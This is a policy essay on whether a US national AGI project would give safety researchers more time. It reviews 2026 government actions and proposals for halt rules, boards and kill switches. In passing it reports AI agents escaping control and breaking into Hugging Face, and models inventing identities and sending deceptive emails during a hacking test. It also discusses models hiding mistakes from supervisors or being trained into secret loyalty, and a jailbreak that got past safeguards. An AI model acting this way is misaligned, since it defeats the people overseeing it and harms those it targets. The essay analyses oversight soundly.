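California has shown that a state can take a private developer to court within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state's attorney general announced a lawsuit against the company on 15 November in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims, but OpenAI's alleged refusal to cooperate is now part of a public case.

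A state could hardly do the same to a federal project. States generally can't sue the federal government without its consent, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established the modern privilege in 1953, after three widows sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber. The government refused to hand over the accident report, and the court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

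Judges can examine classified documents in private, and sometimes do. But somebody has to bring a case first, and people harmed by an escaped model might never learn that it came from the project.

### What public oversight adds

Supporters of a national project can fairly say that private companies have no inspectors general and don't need Congress to renew their budgets. An evaluator inside OpenAI or Anthropic sees only what its agreement with the company allows, while an inspector general has a legal right to the agency's records and can subpoena its contractors. An inspector general can also report a serious or flagrant problem in a letter to the head of the agency, who must send it to Congress within seven days. Voters can remove a president who ignores such warnings, but they have no vote on who runs an AI company.

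Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon surveillance research programme meant to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Newspapers drew attention to it in late 2002, and less than a year later, in 2003, Congress stopped it by cutting off its funding. To stop a private company's research so directly, a legislature would have had to pass a new law regulating it.

But these powers depend heavily on the president and on publicity. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those for Defense and Energy, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, although Congress must be told within 30 days. Congress acted against Total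 Information Awareness after the public learned about it, but some of the research continued under the classified budget.

Private companies have overseers who don't report to the chief executive, such as the California attorney general in OpenAI's case. By contrast, the officials who ran a national project, investigated complaints about it and controlled a researcher's clearance would nearly all work for the president. A president who wanted to hear bad news could learn of the researcher's warning within days and order a delay to the training run. If the president had promised to reach AGI first, the researcher would probably have to rely on Congress, and the committee members who heard her might not be free to tell their colleagues.

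## What did US government control do to safety work in 2026?

In 2026 the US government took more control over frontier AI, which makes the year a partial test of a national project. Officials sometimes decided who could use a model, but they did not decide what companies trained, and they did not merge the companies or pool their computers. We can therefore learn something from 2026 about how officials handle a suspected fault, but almost nothing about whether ending competition between American companies would give safety researchers more time.

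The sample is also hard to generalize from, because Anthropic spent most of the year in a legal fight with the administration. If officials handled a fault in its models badly, that fight may be more to blame than government control itself.

| Measure | Delayed a release? | Delayed development? | Helped find or fix a fault? | Hindered safety staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act threat and supply-chain label, February | No | No | No | Not directly |
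| Executive order, 2 June | Not by itself | No | Set up tests of hacking ability | No |
| Export-control directive, 12 June | Yes, one public model was offline for 19 days | No clear sign | Led to one new safeguard | Yes, foreign staff lost access |
| GPT-5.6 approvals, June and July | Yes, by about 13 days | No clear sign | Allowed more testing | No clear sign |
| Review framework, August | By up to 30 days if companies use it | Possibly | Possibly, but late | Possibly |
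| Talks on government stakes | No | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | No clear sign | No clear sign | No clear sign | No clear sign |

### The February ultimatum

The first confrontation was over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. In January Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's existing contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

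The Pentagon considered Anthropic's limits unnecessary because the law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The principle behind this position is that elected leaders, rather than company executives, should decide how the armed forces use a powerful technology. It is a reasonable principle, and Aschenbrenner also holds it.

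Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Amodei refused. President Biden had used only the act's information-gathering section, to make companies report on their training and tests. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably had the much stronger Title I in mind. It lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize government contracts, and control how they distribute their goods and services. How far these powers reach depends on what the government demands.

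The law would have supported the government if it had wanted only faster access to the same Claude that everyone else uses. Agencies regularly place priority orders, including for software.

A demand for the same model without the contractual limits is harder to judge. The government could say it was changing only the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government was asking for a new product. The regulations normally let a company refuse orders for things it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government on this point.

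The government would have had the most trouble defending an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Anthropic could have argued that the order forced it to express values it rejects. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the comparison is limited.

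Forced retraining is also the demand that would have affected safety work most. Anthropic would have had to build and test a version of Claude without its refusals, probably using some of the people who test new models, and the retraining might have introduced new faults. The other demands were about how a finished model could be used and would have changed correction rounds little.

The administration apparently dropped the threat, so no court had to decide. It instead named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to suppliers from rival countries such as China. The two moves are hard to reconcile, because the threat implied that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel its sale, while the label implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy.

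Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, which filed two lawsuits. In early rulings, a judge in San Francisco stopped the administration from enforcing its ban on Claude, while an appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's exclusion in place, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Anthropic could work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, and defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

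The government's lawyer suggested in May that the real issue was trust, because Anthropic might draw new red lines later. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The Pentagon was still treating the company as a risk in early September, according to OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

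The dispute did not delay a model or expose a fault in one. It may still have harmed safety by showing other developers the consequences of insisting on limits. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The dispute also left Anthropic and the government with little reason to trust each other when the government did find something to worry about in an Anthropic model.

### The June executive order

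Trump signed an order on frontier AI on 2 June. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical one in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The signed order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

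Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement for those models. A company could give the government access for up to 30 days before its first outside partners received the model, and the government would help choose those partners. The order ruled out a mandatory licence.

Companies may be under more pressure to take part than "voluntary" suggests. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their schedules, and warned that companies that didn't take part might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

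The tests cover only the danger from hacking. A model qualifies for review based on its hacking ability, regardless of how honest it is, so one that was mediocre at hacking but hid its mistakes from its supervisors would not qualify. Government testers might notice deception while looking for something else, but the order contains no instruction to look for it.

Three days later, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security made it harder for developers to fix models that the military uses. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a provision that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The government had a good reason for this, because a commander can't rely on a tool that its maker might switch off during an operation.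 But a developer that found a dangerous fault in such a model would need approval before withdrawing or repairing it.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

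On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm, according to someone at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21pm, and users had lost access by about 10pm.

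The letter told Anthropic to block every foreign national from accessing the two models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

The department probably relied on export-control rules, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately through an "is informed" letter, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers this basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet is an export at all. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members also doubted that the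 existing rules covered it.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the order. He said a highly credible partner had shown the government a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, so the government used export controls as a last resort. Another official told Axios that models as strong as Mythos should go through the administration first so it could strengthen its own defences. If the danger was real, officials were right to hurry, because a working jailbreak can spread online within hours, and a detailed public explanation might have spread it faster.

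Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, thought the reaction was out of proportion. The researchers had found flaws by asking the model the kinds of questions people ask when defending their own software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known. The company said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

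The charge that the order was arbitrary is fairly strong. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Only Anthropic received such an order. Officials said that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and restricting only models at that level would be a consistent rule. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, which made it easy to suspect a grudge.

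### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Access came back in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from people writing or debugging software more often. Anthropic doesn't mention retraining the underlying model, so the fix was to the safeguards around it.

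The complete correction round took less than three weeks, and the government took part in most of it. It is the clearest repair credited to any federal measure in 2026. Amazon found and reported the weakness. Anthropic studied the report with officials and Amazon, then built the classifier. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards.

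The repair may have done little to stop attackers. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Haiku 4.5. An attacker blocked by the new classifier could therefore have used another model. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which would mean that the government's own testers thought well of the version it had taken offline. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but it names the rival models, so others can check its claims about them.

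Anthropic would probably have fixed the classifier without a shutdown, since developers can patch these systems while a model stays in use, but the fix might have taken longer. If Sacks is right that Anthropic at first refused to act, the order made the fix urgent when the severity of the problem had been in dispute.

The episode also produced a proposal for settling such disagreements. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, with four questions:

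- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first question. With an agreed scale, officials and the company could have argued about that score on 12 June and perhaps avoided a 90-minute deadline. But the scale measures what a person can make a model do, so it doesn't cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later, when a model misbehaved without anyone asking it to.

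Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. With this help, testers might find more faults than the shutdown did, because they would start before the public had the model.

### The researchers whom the order shut out

The June directive may have harmed safety work most inside Anthropic. A Canadian on the safety team who was investigating odd behaviour in Mythos 5, for example, would have lost access to the model. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude "some of the very researchers needed to fix the problems" that worried the government. Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, but Anthropic described the order as covering any foreign national. The company's statements don't include how many staff were affected or how many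 of them worked on safety.

Outside testers were in the same position. The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and an order that covered foreigners abroad would presumably have covered its staff. In July, after access returned, the institute caught Mythos 5 targeting real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) describes models inventing GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the results don't show how the models behave in normal use. But they reveal a tendency that developers would want to understand, and a lasting ban would have prevented these testers from studying it.

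The directive controlled who could use two finished models, and there is little sign that it slowed the development of new ones. Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists the launch of another model, Sonnet 5, directly below the announcement of Fable 5's return. Foreign capabilities researchers would have lost access along with foreign safety researchers, but the interruption lasted under three weeks, which is too short for outsiders to measure its effect.

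### Customer by customer

While Anthropic's models were still unavailable, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told his staff on 24 June that the model would go first to a small group of partners because of this request, according to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

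The limited release began on 26 June with 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz (2026)). In practice, OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The government wanted time to test the model and to keep criminals and hostile states from using it to hack. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the best route to a wide release, but said it should not become the "long-term default" because it also kept the model from people defending their systems.

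OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, and used some of that time for safety work. Outside experts kept attacking its safeguards by hand while access was limited. OpenAI had already spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks before the preview. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither account mentions a specific fault found in the extra time, though developers don't usually announce every weakness they fix.

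A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the companies alone decided when to release their models. By late June, though, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had called the government's approach a backdoor licensing regime, and Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, had complained that it had no consistent rules.

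Unclear rules also hurt safety work. A team that knows what officials will test can start on those problems months earlier. Without that knowledge, it may prepare for the wrong ones or wait for officials to tell it. But rules can also be too detailed, since a company could train its model to pass the published tests.

The approval checks also didn't cover more dangerous behaviour from a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials had spent the fortnight checking customers for GPT-5.6. Two days after that model's general release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and most of them ran on the unreleased model, which had no customers to check.

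### A framework that the public can't read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the framework itself is unclassified, but the tests and thresholds are classified, and only a few companies had seen a draft. The leading developers agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who were briefed.

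According to their accounts, which Nolan collected, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days, and the government prefers one that is nearly ready to launch over a version from the middle of training.

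Further training can change a model, so testing late means testers examine the version people actually use. But it leaves little time for repairs. Suppose testers discover in the third week that the model hides its mistakes, a habit that started early in training. The company can spend months retraining the model, or it can add a filter and launch on schedule. With customers waiting, the company will be strongly tempted to choose the filter.

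While the government examines a model, the company would reportedly have to keep it in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access, which could matter more than the 30 days. Companies use their newest models to speed up their research, so a strict version of this rule would slow development for up to a month. It would be the only federal measure of 2026 to do so directly. It would also lock out the safety researchers who would have to investigate the testers' findings, unless it exempted them.

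The administration has some reason for secrecy. If the thresholds were published, foreign intelligence services could learn what American models can do, and developers could aim to stay just below the thresholds. Critics object that the secrecy goes much further than these reasons justify. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, who had disliked the Biden administration's rules, predicted that the new ones would be more arbitrary and burdensome.

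### Shares, promises and a task force

The talks about giving the government 5% of OpenAI, and perhaps of its rivals, had no visible effect on safety work, but they could have had one later. Bove puts Anthropic's valuation in May at $965 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $48 billion. If the government had owned such a stake on 12 June, taking Fable 5 offline would have damaged its own investment. That might have made officials question Amazon's report more closely, which would have been useful, but it would also make them slower to act on a serious fault.

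In late September the administration turned to voluntary commitments, and Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each board read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

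The accord covers more of what companies do internally than the release controls did, because an auditor of internal controls could examine how a company runs unreleased models. A board committee might also hear about a fault that managers would rather ignore. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed it, said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

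On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force is a committee for coordinating federal policy, not a national project. It is meant to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not announce that it would have any power over what companies train.

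Clayton's appointment could matter if the government ever has to decide how long American developers can wait. An intelligence chief is well placed to judge how close China is and whether it has stolen a model, but is less obviously qualified to judge whether a model is deceiving its testers. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the job also puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Representative Lori Trahan had argued in August that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

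### Who slowed development down

The clearest delays to training in 2026 came from the companies. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The federal government's two known interventions held back public access for 13 and 19 days.

The difference comes partly from the legal tools that officials used. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and a voluntary review begins when a company offers a model. Neither stops American staff from training a stronger model, whereas the head of a national project could order them to stop.

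It is harder to tell from officials' record in 2026 whether they would use that power for safety. They acted within a day when they believed that outsiders could misuse a model, even though the company was one of the most valuable in the country. They had no comparable control over the unreleased model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. California took OpenAI to court over the incident, while the White House settled for a voluntary accord. A supporter of a national project could answer that officials would act faster if the escaped agents were their own. Officials would also have to explain how the agents got out.

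## Could a national project be designed to allow more time?

If a national project's AI agents escaped, officials might stop work to investigate, or they might play down the danger and carry on. Good rules could make them more likely to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse tried to write such rules in a 2025 paper. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, and considers only how to reduce the risks if it does.

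She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Interviews are better for collecting ideas than for finding out whether they work. Nobody has run an AI project with her seven safety features, so the evidence for them comes mostly from other fields, such as nuclear power, aviation and car manufacturing.

### Getting bad news to the top

Besides quarterly reports, Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount. When she wrote, that amount was a doubling in OpenAI's policy, a fourfold increase in Anthropic's and a sixfold increase in Google DeepMind's. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, even the doubling rule would produce a report only every six months, less often than the quarterly reports. The rule would matter if progress suddenly sped up. With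 a doubling threshold, a tenfold jump in one month would trigger three reports before the next quarterly one.

Teams would also have to report any capability on a prepared list, well before it became dangerous enough to require a pause. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Saving eight hours could matter a lot if a model were escaping, although it makes almost no difference to a three-month correction round. But faster messages wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem in the summer of 2026, because its teams took weeks to understand what they were seeing.

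A national project could include a dissent channel for researchers who disagree with their managers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes one modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. In her version, a representative could argue the case to keep the researcher anonymous, and the researcher could appeal. The panel would have to try to settle the dispute, whereas the leaders of some agencies can note an objection without trying to resolve it. She would also strengthen whistleblower law to protect people who use the channel.

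These measures shorten a round by speeding up its reporting step, but they don't widen the correction window by themselves. If the panel took three months to decide, the project might already be training the next model.

### Who could stop a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. That person would contact a designated colleague, who would never interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the staff member might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision.

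Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power by letting anyone on the production line pull a cord to stop it. Careless or malicious staff might keep stopping an AI project, but if 500 people each raised one false alarm every ten years, and each alarm stopped work for an hour, the project would lose about two days a year. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a weaker version, in which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly.

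The president could order a halt too, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

Emergency halts would add hours or days to the correction window, while the proposed checkpoints could add months or years. The project would need the board's approval before and after the main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access to computers or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

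The nuclear industry already works roughly this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers can't yet produce such a figure, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules strictly would have to stop until the science improved, and she accepts that this would delay AGI. The checkpoints would therefore add more time for safety work than any other feature of her proposal, but leaders in a hurry would also have the most reason to waive them.

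### The board

Congress would give the board legal authority over the training and internal use of the project's largest models. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian technical experts on the board, partly because of the Manhattan Project. In 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear energy, consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding.

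She prefers the example of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Department of Energy has to respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them, so her own board would be considerably more powerful. To limit that power, she would confine her board as far as possible to technical safety and let others decide how to use AI against rivals.

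Finding board members would be difficult. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Many people who know the subject might already work for the project. A board that understood the evidence could allow more time for safety work by refusing approval, though preparing safety cases for it would add some time to each round.

### Auditors, intelligence and automated research

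An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its rules and whether its safety methods worked. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. She keeps this team separate from the people who choose safety measures, who might adjust the estimate to suit a decision they had already made. But experts disagree so widely about AI risk that the estimate might depend mostly on who joined the team.

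Audits would make each round slightly longer, but they would also make it harder to skip testing a fix, so the project would complete more genuine rounds.

A geopolitics division would track China's progress and prepare for crises, including theft of a model, a threat of war and an attempted coup by people inside the project. If the US paused because of a serious danger, the division's plan would be to tell China, offer evidence China could check, and seek a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep this division separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams could use exaggerated reports of Chinese progress to justify going faster.

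Better intelligence about rivals could allow more time for safety work. In the earlier example, a president who heard that a rival might arrive any time between months 15 and 30 planned for month 15, which left time for five rounds. If analysts could narrow the range to months 21 to 27, the same cautious president could wait until month 21 and have time for seven.

Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement, including chips that block forbidden computations. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work. She would put the team in a national laboratory, outside the most secret part of the project, so that it could work with other countries. In 1988, while still rivals, the US and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions. Verification would allow more time for safety work only if governments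 then reached an agreement. Because the prototypes would take so long, work on them should probably start before any national project does.

The last feature is a plan for AI systems that do AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much these systems can speed up development, because human reviewers would struggle to keep up. If development went 30 times as fast, a window of 18 months would shrink to about 18 days. Limiting the speedup to three times would leave six months, enough for two ordinary rounds. The project would also prepare a list of safety problems for these systems to work on, which could shorten rounds.

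| Feature | Effect on the correction window | Effect on a correction round |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | None directly | Shorter |
| Pause rules and checkpoints | Wider, possibly by years | Slightly longer |
| Board | Wider if it withholds approval | Slightly longer |
| Audit and risk teams | Wider if leaders act on their warnings | Slightly longer, but harder to leave unfinished |
| Geopolitics division | Wider if better intelligence lets leaders wait | None |
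| Verification project | Wider if an agreement follows | None |
| Plan for automated research | Wider | Shorter if AI helps with safety work |

### Would the project follow its own rules?

Most of the extra time in this design depends on leaders obeying rules when doing so might mean losing the race. They could appoint a compliant board, accept a weak safety case, or raise the threshold for a pause just before a model crossed it. Hastings-Woodhouse herself warns that if tests were inconclusive, fear of being overtaken might lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe.

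Putting the rules in a statute would help, but presidents sometimes test such laws. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a reason, although the law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner.

The wording of the rule could make a big difference. If the project could train models unless the board objected, a president could remove the obstacle by dismissing the board's members. If training needed the board's approval, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, dismissing the members would leave nobody to give it, and the project would have to stop or openly break the law. But in a classified project, very few people might know that the law had been broken.

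Hadshar and Davidson raise a broader objection in their Forethought note, arguing that a single project's checks and balances would be "easier to go back on" than competition. The checks are a matter of policy, whereas competing companies depend on their customers for survival. A company that stops selling its best models loses business to one that still does, but a project with no domestic rival could withdraw its models from the public and lose very little. They write that they have seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough to stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

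The objection is strongest for public access and outside scrutiny, and much weaker for pauses, since competition gives companies a reason to break promises to wait. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because of its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse reasonably replies that a single project could set one standard for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Its leaders might still abandon the standard because of competition from China.

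### Too much power in one place

Hadshar and Davidson's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power, whether or not it gave researchers more time. No other Western developer would have comparable models, and the rest of the world would probably get less use of them. The project would also become more closely tied to the government, because the president could give much more attention to one project than to each of several.

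A small group might use the project to seize permanent control. It could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and there would be fewer independent experts to discover this. A correction round would be least able to fix a hidden loyalty that the project's leaders had put there, because a researcher who found it would be reporting it to those same leaders.

Their best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad" because of these risks, but they are very unsure. This view depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is less than 10%, and they acknowledge that many others think it is higher. Someone who thinks the chance is 50%, and that a project would cut it substantially, could reasonably accept more concentrated power.

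They are more confident that whether a project is good or bad matters more than whether there is one project or several. Among other things, they suggest limiting the project to the main phase of training and to safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as strong as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would bring back some of the outside users and experts who find faults.

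### An allied partnership

A project could include American allies without giving them control. In 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a US-led partnership in which governments and companies from allied countries would jointly carry out frontier training runs. He argued that this partnership could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by large technology companies or a single state.

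The partnership's contracts would determine who could order a pause. If Washington paid for most of the work and owned the data centres, the president would probably have the final say. The allies' strongest leverage would be their control over supplies. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines could slow the project's growth over several years, but it wouldn't stop a training run already under way.

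Allied researchers could shorten rounds of safety work if they had access to the models. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share a lot of secret intelligence with the US, so their testers might get clearances fairly quickly. A partnership with these countries would still exclude most Chinese researchers. It would have more talent and better control of the chip supply than a purely American project, which could increase its lead over China and so leave more time for safety work.

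That larger lead could also provoke China. *The Hopium Wars* criticizes a related strategy, the "entente", in which democracies secure the AI supply chain and seek a clear advantage, even a temporary one. It argues that only machines would win an AGI race between the US and China. If that is right, adding allies to one side wouldn't solve the problem. An allied partnership gives China little reason to slow down while the partnership pauses, so the pause would depend mainly on China being unable to catch up.

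### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that would give allied governments more control. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside it.

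The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so any four of them could block one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that limiting other countries' influence to a few important decisions is meant to make the plan acceptable to the US and avoid too much bureaucracy.

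The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists releasing a model's weights and deploying a model as major decisions, but not starting a training run. The US could therefore start a training run over its allies' objections, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. It could also order a pause by itself.

The allies would have another way to stop the work. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, each would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed. Forethought intends these measures to stop the US from seizing the project after it builds AGI, but they could also enforce a safety pause.

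This answers Hadshar and Davidson better than rules on paper do, because a president can't dismiss a foreign government that holds part of the key. The answer is incomplete, though, because a model has to be decrypted before anyone can use it, and someone at the data centre might then copy it. Forethought also suspects that the US would not accept the kill switches. It mentions an alternative in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

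Member governments could see much more of the evidence than they could in a US project, which might help detect faults sooner. But officials from nine countries might take longer to agree on a fix. The plan would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project could get far enough ahead to slow down later. As with a national project, the lead adds time only if the members then choose to wait.

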